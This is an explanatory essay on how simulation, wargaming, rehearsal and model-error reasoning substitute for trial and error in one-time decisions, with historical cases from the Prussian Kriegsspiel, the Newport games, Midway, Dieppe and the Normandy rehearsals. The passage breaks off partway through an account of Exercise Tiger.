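# Simulation, Wargaming and Rehearsal for Decisions That Can Be Made Only Once

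## Why some decisions cannot be learned by trying, and what people do instead

Simulation, wargaming and rehearsal are ways to prepare for an action. Organisations use them for ordinary purposes like training pilots, but they matter most for unrepeatable decisions, where failure removes the chance to try again or does too much harm to serve as a lesson. Examples include landing an army on a defended coast, setting off the first nuclear explosion, putting a crew on the Moon and deliberately cooling the climate. People have to learn about such events from substitutes. Staff officers were playing wargames by the 1820s, twentieth-century engineers and physicists added computed models and tests of individual parts, and computer programs now train robots and act as opponents.

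### How trial and error works, and where it fails

Trial and error means acting, observing the result, correcting the action and repeating. A gunner who fires at a distant target, watches where the shell lands and adjusts the barrel will usually hit within a few rounds, without knowing the wind at altitude, the wear on the barrel or the age of the powder, because the adjustments compensate for all of them. If the gunner has only one shell, each of those quantities matters, as does any other that the gunner has never thought of. Trial and error is hard to replace because it works even on causes that nobody has identified. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, report general agreement among social scientists that complex decisions need trial and error. However good the analysis, they write, uncertainty at the outset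 makes errors inevitable, and people improve their choices by attending to those errors.

Sometimes the first attempt destroys the chance of a second. Allied troops rehearsed the 1944 Normandy landings many times on English beaches, but the first real landing would show the defenders where the attack was coming, and a defeated army could not try again the following week. In other cases a second attempt is physically possible, but a first failure would do too much harm. NASA could have built another spacecraft if it had lost an Apollo crew on the Moon, but nobody proposed learning to land there by trial and error.

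The results of a trial can also come too late to use. According to Morone and Woodhouse, persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. People kept using all three in the meantime. A government that tried to cool the climate would face a similar delay, and it would be running the test on the whole planet. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a general problem for regulators, who need enough knowledge of a technology's risks to choose a response and enough control to carry it out, when the conditions that support one are in tension with those that support the other.

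These obstacles overlap and vary in degree. Even when an action as a whole happens only once, people can usually repeat parts of it, and the substitutes for trial and error rely on this.

### Four substitutes

In a rehearsal, real people carry out the planned action with real equipment, but without the real target or the real consequences. In a component test, people actually test one part of a system, or a smaller version of it, when they can't try the whole. In a simulation, planners use a model to work out what an action would do. The model may be physical, like a scale model in a wind tunnel, but since the 1940s it has more often been a set of equations on a computer. In a wargame, people (or programs standing in for them) make the decisions of opposing sides under rules or an umpire.

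| Substitute | What stays real | What a stand-in replaces | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | The people, their equipment, the time each step takes | The target and the danger | Whatever the target would do in response |
| Component test | The physical behaviour of the part | The rest of the system, and often the full size | Faults between parts, or at full scale only |
| Computed simulation | Only the measurements and physical laws that went into the model | The whole system and its surroundings | Causes that the modellers left out |
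| Wargame | Choice against an opponent who also chooses | Forces, terrain, the effects of combat | Outcomes that the rules or the umpire get wrong |

The boundaries between simulation, wargaming and rehearsal are loose. In the Apollo simulators, real astronauts flew a computer-simulated spacecraft. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) uses "simulation" for any method of running a model over time, including methods with live elements, so much of what the table lists as rehearsal would count as simulation there.

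People run these exercises to predict an outcome, to find faults in a plan, or to train the people who will carry it out. Large organisations sometimes separate such purposes in their planning documents. For example, the DoD (1995) master plan for simulation has separate parts for acquisition, analysis and training. But it is easy to run an exercise for one purpose and then interpret the results as if it had been run for another.

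Prediction requires the most accuracy. A planner who wants to know how many landing craft will reach the beach needs a model whose answer is close to the true number. Finding faults requires much less. If a rehearsal shows two columns arriving at the same crossroads at the same hour, the plan has a fault, even if the rehearsal was unrealistic in most other ways. But a rehearsal that finds no faults is only weak evidence that the plan is sound, because it could expose only faults whose causes were present in it. Training aims to change the people and may leave the plan alone. Instructors can make engines fail far more often than they normally do, which improves the training but makes the exercise worthless as a forecast. People probably confuse these purposes most often in wargames. One play of a game follows only one of many possible paths, so winning it is almost no evidence about the odds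 of winning in the field, though the game may well reveal a move that nobody on the staff had considered.

### Fidelity and validation

Fidelity is how closely a model or rehearsal matches reality in the respects that decide the outcome. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Evaluating fidelity of a simulation* describes the institute's scheme for having human evaluators score a training simulator on a six-point scale, covering what trainees see, hear and touch as well as how the system behaves. The researchers insist that evaluators can rate a simulator only against the task it supports. A plywood cockpit with the switches in the right places may have enough fidelity for a crew to practise a checklist but none for judging height above the ground.

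Validation, as used here, means checking a model's predictions against observations that were not used to build it. Verification, in DoD's usage, means checking that a model matches its developers' description and specifications. A model can pass verification and still misrepresent the world. DoD defines validation a little more loosely than this report does, because it has modellers use real-world data to refine the model's accuracy during the process. A model's agreement with data already used to tune it is only weak evidence that it is accurate.

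Models of one-time actions are hard to validate because the action yields no data to compare them with until it is over. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), whose original version drew on the findings of the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, is meant to reduce the risk in decisions that rest on models. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a software company's glossary page, a model reaches the standard's top level of validation only when all its outputs compare well with data from the real system. Before a one-time action, modellers have to use evidence from parts, smaller versions or similar past events instead. They then have to argue that a model that agrees with this evidence will also agree with the real case, which nobody can check in advance.

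A simulation shows only what its builders' assumptions imply, which may surprise them, so running the same model more often adds no new observations of the world. Yang and Gerstenberg found something similar on a small scale in human learners. People crossed grids with hazardous tiles, and some also planned alternative routes after seeing how each crossing went. The imagined routes contained fewer hazards than the real ones, but the people who planned them showed no sign of having learned the grid better than those who only crossed it.

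### When the model itself may be wrong

Model error is the difference between a model and reality, whether it comes from wrong numbers, missing causes or mistaken reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for it in an estimate of risk. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they argue, the figure is really the probability of disaster *given that the argument behind it is sound*. The full probability has a second part:

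P(failure) = P(failure | model right) × P(model right) + P(failure | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". "Right" means adequate for predicting the features that matter at the precision the question requires. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes but fails for the orbits of electrons.

Suppose engineers compute a one in a million risk of failure. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that their model is wrong, and that if it is wrong the risk of failure is one in a hundred. Then:

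P(failure) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001 + 0.00001 = 0.000011

The total risk is about 11 in a million, eleven times the computed figure, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possibility that the model is wrong. Better engineering that cut the computed risk a thousandfold, to one in a billion, would still leave the total at about 10 in a million. Halving the chance that the model is wrong would lower it to about 6 in a million. Ord and colleagues use a more extreme case, in which a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the chance that the report is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the estimate rises to just over one in a million.

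One in a thousand looks like a low estimate of the chance that an expert's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They sort the possible flaws into three kinds. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth from its loss of heat before anyone knew of radioactivity. The model may apply a good theory too narrowly. Or someone may have made an error in the calculation, as happened with a search routine in the standard Java libraries, which had a bug for nine years that appeared only with very large lists.

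Their main test case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of it. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about thirty steps, and if each had only a one in ten thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk. The analysis did have a gap, because it relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, and no one would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom repaired the argument in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, and put the risk even lower, at under one in a trillion per year.

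The same reasoning applies to the much smaller numbers experts sometimes give. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. That figure is a probability within a model, and it can be the chance of the actual disaster only if the argument behind it has a similarly tiny chance of being wrong.

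The method's weak point is P(failure | model wrong), for which there is seldom any evidence. Ord and colleagues admit this and work backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, then with 6.5 billion people at stake, the second term (the probability that the safety argument is flawed and disaster follows) must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the argument has a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15%. They show that nobody had given a reason to think the risk was that low, but not that it was higher.

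Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong can lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but it raises a tiny estimate because almost any alternative is larger. Ord and colleagues add that this correction hardly matters when the computed risk is already substantial, perhaps moving 10% to 10.001%. That depends on the model being very probably right, which is a fair assumption for collider physics and a poor one for an invasion. If the planners' model has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and the odds of failure are even if it is, a computed risk of 10% becomes 18%.

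People can reduce the second term. An independent argument for the same conclusion helps, because both arguments would have to fail. It also helps to have other people repeat the calculation, or to have a "red team" argue that the danger is real. Where a model also predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, analysts can validate it indirectly by comparing those predictions with the record.

### Anticipation and resilience

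Models are fallible, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people must rely on foresight when they cannot learn by trial and error. He defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and even world wars by going through them repeatedly. With existential risks, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People therefore have to foresee new threats and take decisive preventive action before anything has happened, despite the sacrifices this requires.

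The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had argued nearly the opposite for years. *Trial Without Error* (1979), his letter to *American Scientist* after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, attacked the principle that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against error. He thought the steam engine would never have passed that test. He argued that the harms that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred, so a society that tries to guard against all of them uses up the resources it will need for the one it missed. *Searching for Safety* (1988) turned this into a general theory. In a passage reproduced in *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007), he describes anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind" that tries to predict and prevent dangers. Resilience is the capacity to cope with dangers once they have appeared. He held that resilience is usually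 better, because many people making small trials discover hazards while the hazards are still small.

Wildavsky and Bostrom disagree less than this suggests. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already accepted that people need to anticipate difficulties they could not recover from when the slightest error could spread into catastrophe. The 1979 letter calls for a balance, with protection against only the most likely or most dangerous evils. Bostrom applies his rule to only one category of risk and counts most of history's disasters as endurable. A government could therefore consistently follow Wildavsky on pesticides and Bostrom on extinction.

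Bostrom and Wildavsky disagree mainly about which cases belong in Bostrom's category and what evidence is needed to put them there. For Bostrom, some subjective probability of the bad outcome is enough, even if the outcome later turns out to have been physically impossible. Wildavsky would say that almost any new technology could meet that test, and that proving the absence of harm is ruinously expensive. He also doubted how good the foresight would be: "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." The model-error rule gives this doubt some support, since an argument that predicts catastrophe may also be flawed. But an unsurvivable error is still unsurvivable when foresight is poor, and the great majority of Wildavsky's examples are technologies whose early failures left many survivors who could improve them. Bostrom has the stronger argument in the narrow class of cases where a failure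 would not leave such survivors. Ord and colleagues offer a partial test for which cases belong in this class. If nobody can name a plausible way for an act to cause disaster, as with dropping a pencil, refraining is as likely to be fatal as acting, so the two risks cancel out.

Morone and Woodhouse found that regulators deliberately tested suspect substances and reactor parts to find errors early and at a small scale, instead of waiting for experience to reveal them. Organisations that run nuclear plants and airlines similarly treat near misses as warnings that come without the harm of an accident, according to *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*. Both practices supply the errors that Wildavsky thought indispensable without the one that Bostrom says must never happen. How much people learn depends on how many of the real causes are present in the test. Nearly all of them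 are present in a near miss at a working reactor, while in a battle on a map table the umpire decides most of them.

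## Wargames before battle: from the Prussian staff to Midway, 1824 to 1942

In 1824 Georg von Reisswitz, a Prussian artillery officer, published the rules of a map game called Kriegsspiel ("war game"), and the Prussian general staff soon had its officers playing it. Navies later adapted the method to war at sea. By 1942 German, American and Japanese officers had played through campaigns before fighting them, and enough is known about some of these games to compare them with the actual campaigns.

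### How the Prussian game worked

Two teams of officers sat where they could not see each other's maps, while an umpire kept a third map with the true positions of both sides. The players wrote orders, as they would in the field, and the umpire held each order back for as long as a rider would have needed to deliver it. He then moved the troops as far as they could march in the two minutes that each turn represented, and told each team only what its own men could have seen. As a result, a commander might easily send a battalion to attack a village that the enemy had already left.

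The umpire used dice and tables to determine losses in combat. The tables gave the damage that a given number of muskets or guns would do at a given range, and a die roll made the result better or worse than average. Reisswitz took his figures partly from Prussian firing trials, so the game combined a kind of component test with chance and the choices of two opponents.

The tables were slow to use and could not cover everything. In the 1870s some Prussian officers dropped most of them and let an experienced umpire decide what happened. This made play faster, but the outcome depended on the umpire's judgement and his willingness to rule against his superiors. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, warns that games can produce "valid-looking garbage" as well as valid knowledge. An umpire with a stake in the result is one source of such unreliable findings.

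Officers at first used such games mostly to teach tactics, according to *Improving Operational Wargaming* (Hanson, 2016), a study written at a US Army staff college. They began using them to test actual war plans later, after German officers had passed the method to Japan and a naval lieutenant, William McCarty Little, had introduced it at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island.

### The Newport games

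Between the world wars, games took up most of the course at Newport. The naval historian Norman Friedman explains in a 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution that each year's games ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually on all or part of the plan for a war with Japan. Records survive of 318 games played from 1919 to 1941. Of the 136 that dealt with strategy, 127 concerned Japan.

Play began on charts. Each team plotted its fleet on tracing paper, and the umpires combined the tracks on a master plot to see when the fleets would meet. The players then moved to a tiled floor and manoeuvred lead ships, most under an inch long, in moves that each represented three minutes of battle. The gunfire for a single move required 45 calculations, so a move could take an hour to play. At their longest the rules ran to 160 pages, about a quarter of them on aircraft. Officers who had never flown learned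 from the games what aircraft could do. Friedman's best-known example is Raymond Spruance, a cruiser specialist who commanded carriers at Midway.

In the Hoover Institution's recorded discussion *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), Friedman also says that students at Newport played both sides, and each side was free to make things go very wrong for the other. British and (he suspects) Japanese officers tended instead to play through their own operation and look for what might go wrong.

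The most influential game was the Big Game of 1933. The American plan, which officers called the "through ticket to Manila", was to steam straight across the Pacific and relieve the Philippines. The American side won the sea battle, as it usually did, because it had more ships. But Captain Van Auken, who evaluated the games for the college, noticed that most of the surviving battleships had underwater damage. They would have to anchor in the southern Philippines, where there were no dry docks, and run their pumps until the pumps failed. The Japanese would go home, repair their ships and win the war. Van Auken's report went to the Chief of Naval Operations, who replaced the plan with a step-by-step advance from base to base.

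The 1933 game was valuable because the fleet's victory raised the question of where it would go for repairs, not because it forecast that the plan would work. Anyone could check that the docks did not exist, whether or not they trusted the dice. Wong, in *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, quotes a thesis that Chester Nimitz wrote as a student at Newport in 1923, which already argued that the fleet would have to seize a series of bases on its way west. The game probably settled an old argument by showing senior officers the consequences of advancing without them.

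Players could also use the games to get the answer they wanted. After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited fleet sizes, Admiral William Sims, the college's president, used game results to argue that the United States had made a bad bargain. According to Friedman, Sims had assumed British guns were more powerful than they were, and the American fleet did rather better with the proper figures.

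### How much the games foresaw

Nimitz commanded the Pacific Fleet for most of the war. In October 1960 he told an audience at Newport that so many people had fought the war with Japan in the college's game rooms, in so many ways, that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise". His one exception was the kamikazes, the Japanese pilots who deliberately crashed their aircraft into ships.

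The remark is still the most famous endorsement of wargames, but it is not accurate. *Planning for the Kamikazes* (Hanley, 2017) calls it an overstatement and lists counterexamples from Wayne Hughes, a retired navy captain and professor. The games did not predict the Solomons campaign, the double advance through New Guinea and the central Pacific, the replacement of battleships by carriers, the size of the supply fleet the navy would have to build, or how far the navy would be outclassed through most of 1942.

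Some of the errors came from poor intelligence. The players could not know how thick Japanese deck armour was, and they did not know how good Japanese torpedoes were. The Hoover Institution's *Wargaming* (2026), a set of discussion questions, also lists Japanese skill at night fighting as largely unforeseen. But Friedman reports that night torpedo attacks were almost routine in the games. Both can be true if the players expected the tactic but underrated the torpedoes and the crews. At Tassafaronga in November 1942 a force of eight Japanese destroyers, surprised at night, torpedoed four American heavy cruisers and sank one.

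The rules caused other errors. To keep luck from deciding a game, the designers left out the possibility that a single shell could blow up a ship. The British battlecruiser Hood, which exploded in 1941 within minutes of opening fire, would have survived in a Newport game. The omission is sensible in a game meant to teach judgement, because students learn little from a freak result, but it removes a kind of event that a planner with only one attempt has to worry about.

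Nimitz may also be an unreliable witness, because he was speaking to the college about itself, and Sea History (2020), a maritime history magazine, remarks that he was playing to his audience. Even if his claim were true, it would be weak evidence that the games could predict a war. The 127 imagined wars with Japan were likely to include something resembling most real events, along with many things that never happened, and a commander in 1942 could not have told from the records which to expect.

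Hanley defends a weaker claim, that repeated games allowed Nimitz to understand events as they happened and adjust his strategy. Jon Scott Logel, who teaches wargaming at the college, goes further in a 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution, arguing that the games succeeded by training habits of mind, not by predicting events. He cites a speech that Nimitz gave at Newport five days before Pearl Harbor, praising the graduates' reasoning and their ability to reach supporting decisions while working separately. This is better evidence than the 1960 remark, since Nimitz did not yet know how the war would go. Still, he was complimenting graduates at their graduation, and nobody can rerun the Pacific war with admirals who had never played. Logel's account also leaves out the best-documented success, a 1933 game that revealed a specific fault in a specific plan.

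### Two views of the Ardennes

French and German officers both rehearsed an attack through the Ardennes, the wooded hills of southern Belgium and Luxembourg, before it happened. In early summer 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat ran a map exercise in which German motorised and armoured troops came through the hills towards the River Meuse. He concluded that they could reach the river in about 60 hours and cross it within another day.

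General Maurice Gamelin, the head of the French army, replied that Prételat had assumed the worst, and that reserves would reach the threatened sector in time. Many French officers also believed that an attacker would have to stop at the Meuse for days to bring up heavy artillery. Gamelin had a point, because an exercise built on the worst case shows what could happen but not how likely it is. But his answer depended on the French reserves arriving before the German columns, and the French needed to know whether they would, even if they thought the attack improbable. In May 1940 German tanks reached the Meuse on the evening of the third day of the attack. The Germans crossed on the fourth, using dive-bombers in place of much of the heavy artillery, and the French reserves arrived too late to drive them back.

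The Germans had studied the same race from the other side. Wong describes how General Franz Halder, chief of the army general staff, commissioned dozens of games on ways of attacking France and the Low Countries. Ulrich Liss, an intelligence officer who specialised in Western armies, played Gamelin as slow to recognise the main attack and slow to react, which helped persuade Halder to put the main effort in the Ardennes. The outcome depended on Liss's judgement of Gamelin, which no table of losses could have supplied. Liss was right, but the plan would have been in serious trouble against a quicker French command.

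### The Japanese games for Pearl Harbor and Midway

The Japanese navy used wargames well in September 1941, eight months before its notorious Midway game, when its planners played the attack on Pearl Harbor. Captain Kanji Ogawa, who had watched American defence exercises there in the 1930s, led the American side. His patrols found the approaching fleet, his forces disrupted both waves of the attack, and Japan lost two carriers. The planners changed the route so that the carriers came from the north, with a fast run on the last night, and played again. The second game went much as the real attack did. Vice Admiral Hansaku Yoshioka, who took part, later complained that the umpires had favoured Japan in these games too, but the planners had still changed the plan after a bad result and tested the change.

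Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of the Combined Fleet, planned to seize Midway, an atoll north-west of Hawaii, in June 1942 and draw the American carriers into battle. His staff assumed that the carriers would be at Pearl Harbor when the attack began and would need three days to arrive. In the first days of May, his commanders gathered on the battleship Yamato to wargame the operation. Yamamoto's chief of staff, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, ran the game and was its chief umpire.

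In the most famous incident, the American side found the Japanese carriers and sent land-based bombers from Midway to attack them. An umpire, Lieutenant Commander Masatake Okumiya, threw the dice and got nine hits, enough to sink two carriers, Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki overruled him and cut the hits to three, which kept Akagi afloat but still sank Kaga. Kaga was back in play when the officers gamed later operations against New Caledonia and Fiji. In the actual battle on 4 June, American aircraft wrecked both ships and two other carriers.

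Many writers have taken this as a warning that Ugaki suppressed. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* gives the case for him. The attackers in the game were high-level bombers, and in the real battle B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers and scored no hits, fewer than the three Ugaki allowed. The blog post *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011) also defends the return of Kaga. A reader's comment there, citing the historian Alan Zimm, points out that playing the Fiji operation without the ships it required made no sense. If Japan really lost them, it would have to cancel the operation, as it later did.

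Ugaki's ruling was therefore a reasonable correction to the tables, though counting only hits left out the other effects bombers could have. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 006* credits the long series of failed attacks, by aircraft from Midway and torpedo bombers from the American carriers, with keeping the Japanese from readying a counterstrike on their decks. Dive-bombers from two American carriers then arrived at the same time and set three Japanese carriers on fire.

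The evidence for the story is also thin. No records of the game survive, and the account comes from a book that the pilot Mitsuo Fuchida published in 1951. Fuchida was wrong or untruthful about several other events of the war. His co-author, Okumiya, was the umpire whom Ugaki had overruled, so he knew what had happened but was hardly neutral.

A second ruling is much harder to defend. According to Hanson, the player commanding the American fleet brought his carriers up early and struck the Japanese from the flank, badly damaging their carriers. An umpire declared the move "impossible", put the American carriers back and had the turn replayed, although the player pleaded with him in tears. In the real battle, the American carriers were able to attack at essentially the same time and place because American codebreakers had read Japanese signals. The umpire could not have known this, but his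 ruling made one of the plan's assumptions a rule of the game, so further play could not test it.

The writer Matthew Caffrey, whom the blog post quotes, accepts that the bombers would have missed and says Ugaki's real failure was not asking what would happen if the Americans struck first. Yamamoto did raise this at the end of the game, when he asked what the carriers would do if an American fleet surprised them while their aircraft were away attacking Midway. Commander Minoru Genda, the carrier force's air officer, answered with a slogan that meant roughly "We'll wipe them out!" Yamamoto was not satisfied and told Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, to hold half of his torpedo-carrying aircraft in reserve against American ships. Peter Perla, an authority on wargaming whom Wong quotes, likewise thinks that changing a few die rolls did little harm and that the failure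 was ignoring the issues that came up in play.

The planners changed the Pearl Harbor plan after its first game and played it again. After the Midway game, they had Yamamoto's spoken order to keep a reserve of aircraft armed with torpedoes, but nobody played through an American ambush to test whether this would be enough. The reserve could strike back only if scouts found the American ships in time and the aircraft were still carrying torpedoes. On the morning of 4 June, before his scouts had reported any American ships, Nagumo ordered the reserve rearmed with bombs for a second attack on Midway. He later reversed the order, but the aircraft were still in their hangars when the American dive-bombers arrived.

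## Rehearsing an invasion: Dieppe, Normandy and later raids practised on replicas

On 19 August 1942, about 6,000 Allied soldiers, most of them Canadian, landed at the French port of Dieppe and lost more than half their number in nine hours. The Japanese had tried out their Midway plan on a map, but the Allies meant the Dieppe raid itself to be partly a trial. They expected to invade France, believed they would need a port to do it, and wanted to know whether they could seize one. They were also responding to Stalin's demands for a second front, and the Royal Air Force wanted to draw German fighters into a large battle.

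### The raid on Dieppe

The troops were to take the town, wreck its airfield, radar station and docks, and leave within 15 hours. Commandos would attack the coastal batteries on either side. Infantry would land on the inner flanks to seize the headlands, and half an hour later two battalions and a regiment of tanks would land directly in front of the town. Combined Operations Headquarters, the British organisation in charge of amphibious attacks, had first proposed landing only on the flanks. According to the Admiralty's *Raid on Dieppe (Naval Operations)* (1959), General Bernard Montgomery objected that those troops would have too far to go and proposed the frontal assault. At that stage, everyone agreed that a heavy air bombardment should come first.

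*Operation JUBILEE* (Goodman 2008), a staff-college paper by a Canadian officer, traces how the Dieppe plan lost its bombardment. Naval planners had doubted the frontal assault from the start, but their army and air force colleagues had reassured them that bombing would leave the defenders too confused to resist for long. On 5 June the commanders dropped the night bombing because they thought it would alert the garrison and block the streets with rubble. The naval commander then asked for a battleship or another large warship to make up for the bombers, but the Admiralty had already refused to send one into the Channel. That left the 4-inch guns of eight destroyers and some brief air attacks. Each decision had a reason, but the commanders were planning in separate headquarters. They kept the frontal assault without the bombing they had used to justify it, so the plan now depended on surprise.

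The force rehearsed on the Dorset coast in June, in two exercises named Yukon. In the first, landing craft put men ashore in the wrong places and the tanks came late. The second went well enough for Lord Louis Mountbatten, the head of Combined Operations, to approve the raid. The exercises could expose bad navigation because they used real boats at sea, but because no one fired at the troops, they could not show what would happen to infantry facing defenders who had not been bombed.

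On the day, the boats on the eastern side ran into a German convoy before dawn. One group of commandos destroyed its battery, almost the only success of the morning. At Puys, east of the town, the Royal Regiment of Canada landed below cliffs under machine-gun fire, and only 65 of its 554 men came back to England. In front of Dieppe, 29 tanks got ashore, but none could get past the anti-tank walls blocking the streets. The Canadian commander, Major General John Roberts, had poor communications and believed that one battalion was making progress, so he sent his reserve onto the same beach.

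In *Dieppe*, a chapter of the Canadian Army's official history, Stacey (1955) counts 3,367 casualties among roughly 5,000 Canadians, including 907 dead and 1,946 prisoners. The German army lost a little over 300 men. In *The Planning, Intelligence, Execution and Aftermath of the Dieppe Raid*, Henry (1996) judges that the casualties were the heaviest of any Western Allied operation of the war in proportion to the forces involved.

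Goodman blames a plan that had become inflexible, with each step depending on the one before it succeeding on time. German officers who captured a copy of the orders made a similar complaint. Stacey thinks this criticism is overstated, because the orders left individual units more freedom than their length suggests, and at least one officer used it to change his route inland. The German Fifteenth Army gave a simpler explanation, that the attackers lacked artillery support and had underestimated the defences. This fits the evidence better, since more freedom would have done little for the men at Puys, who could hardly leave the beach.

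### Did Dieppe teach the Allies how to land in Normandy?

Mountbatten later said that "the battle of D-Day was won on the beaches of Dieppe". The Admiralty's historians agreed that applying the lessons of Dieppe was the key to the later landings. Both were judging an operation in which they or their service had taken part. In *Operation JUBILEE*, another Canadian officer's staff-college paper, Frederickson (2012) argues that the official lessons were either known beforehand or too obvious to need learning. The best way to judge the dispute is to trace particular changes to their origins.

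On fire support, Frederickson is right that the knowledge was old. Combined Operations put the need for overwhelming fire first among its lessons, but the British had already seen naval guns fail to silence the defenders at Gallipoli in 1915, and by 1938 the US Navy had adopted a landing manual, based on Marine Corps work, that covered the subject. The Dieppe planners knew they needed a heavy bombardment and included one in their first outline, but later gave it up. The raid may have made it harder for later commanders to do the same. In 1944 the navies did bring battleships to the French coast, but by then the Allies had also landed in North Africa, Sicily and Italy and had won control of the air, so Dieppe was not the only reason. Its influence is clearer in close support near the shore. Combined Operations reported that it had no vessel able to provide this, and the British later converted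 landing craft to carry guns and rockets.

The idea of an artificial harbour also came before the raid. Winston Churchill sent Mountbatten a note about floating piers in May 1942, three months before Dieppe, though the Mulberry harbours used in Normandy were designed and built later. John Hughes-Hallett, the raid's naval commander, claimed that Dieppe had proved the Allies could not capture a port undamaged, and Frederickson accepts that it strengthened that belief. But the raid was a poor test. The attackers had neither bombers nor heavy guns, so nobody could tell from their failure how a properly supported attack would have gone. The conclusion was probably still right, because a bombardment heavy enough to beat the defenders might have wrecked the docks. And when American troops took Cherbourg from the landward side in June 1944, the Germans had already demolished much of its harbour.

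Specialised armour is the clearest example of what Normandy owed to Dieppe. At Dieppe, engineers on foot were supposed to blow gaps in the anti-tank walls, but many were hit before they got there. A Canadian engineer, Lieutenant J. J. Donovan, then proposed carrying them inside a tank. The result was the AVRE, a Churchill tank with a short-range mortar for smashing concrete, which landed on the British and Canadian beaches in 1944. Other special vehicles predated the raid. The engineer Nicholas Straussler, for example, had tested a swimming tank in 1941. The Normandy planners also only partly followed the Combined Operations report's advice on tanks. It recommended landing them only after infantry and engineers had dealt with the obstacles and defences, but the planners scheduled swimming tanks to arrive minutes before the first infantry.

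The historian J. L. Granatstein, quoted in Legion Magazine, thinks that the better training, landing craft and armour would likely have come without Dieppe. That seems right for most of the ideas. But Frederickson also concedes that the raid prompted the British to create a permanent naval assault force, Force J, though he objects that they should not have needed a disaster to see the need for one. This is a fair criticism of the planners, but it does not show that the disaster had no effect, since people often fail to act on a rule they know until they have seen the consequences.

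The enemy also learned from the raid, which does not happen when a component is tested in a wind tunnel. The German commander in the west had the captured orders translated and told his staffs to study them for coastal defence, but warned that the Allies would do things differently next time.

### Testing the invasion in parts

The Allies could not try out the Normandy landings in full, so they tested as many parts as they could. Scientists suspected that the beaches had soft clay and peat under the sand, which might not bear tanks. On the last night of 1943, two British commandos, Major Logan Scott-Bowden and Sergeant Bruce Ogden-Smith, swam ashore in Normandy and drilled samples while German sentries patrolled nearby. In January they surveyed what became Omaha Beach, working from a midget submarine. Meanwhile, engineers drove tanks over similar ground on the Norfolk coast and developed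 a vehicle that unrolled matting over soft patches. In north Devon, American assault teams practised against copies of German pillboxes.

The larger exercises combined these elements. The government cleared about 3,000 people from farms and villages around Slapton Sands, in south Devon, where the shingle beach resembled the one codenamed Utah. American forces held 12 exercises there between 31 December 1943 and 6 May 1944. According to Historic England's *Witnessing Exercise Tiger*, the last two were full dress rehearsals, Tiger for Utah and Fabius I for Omaha. At the same time as Fabius I, British and Canadian troops rehearsed further east along the coast for their own beaches.

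### Exercise Tiger

Exercise Tiger, held from 22 to 30 April 1944, was meant to take the whole Utah force, about 30,000 men under Rear Admiral Don Moon, through every stage of the operation: the move to the ports, the loading, a voyage as long as the real crossing, the landing and the advance inland. The vehicles carried full tanks of fuel and far more ammunition than the exercise needed. Warships were to fire live shells over the landing craft so that inexperienced soldiers would know the noise and the smell.

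The first landing was due at 07:30 on 27 April. Part of the convoy was late, so about five minutes before the landing Moon ordered an hour's delay. Some landing craft did not receive the order and landed at the original time. Warships following the new schedule shelled the beach with those men on it, and the men had no way to tell the ships to stop. Nobody knows how many died. Historians for the UK government put the number at 110, and some accounts give figures as high as 450. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Exercise Tiger Debacle, 28 April 1944* notes that US Army records contain nothing near the higher figure, and suggests that local people later merged these deaths with those at sea the following night.

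That night eight tank landing ships, large, slow and full of vehicles and support troops, were crossing Lyme Bay with the second wave. The destroyer assigned to protect them, HMS Scimitar, had stayed in port after colliding with a landing craft, and its replacement sailed too late because of a misunderstanding. Their only escort was HMS Azalea, a small, slow corvette. The convoy's sailing orders also omitted an instruction to change radio frequency, so the American ships were listening on the wrong one. When British shore stations detected fast German torpedo boats, they warned Azalea, whose captain assumed that the landing ships had heard the warning too.

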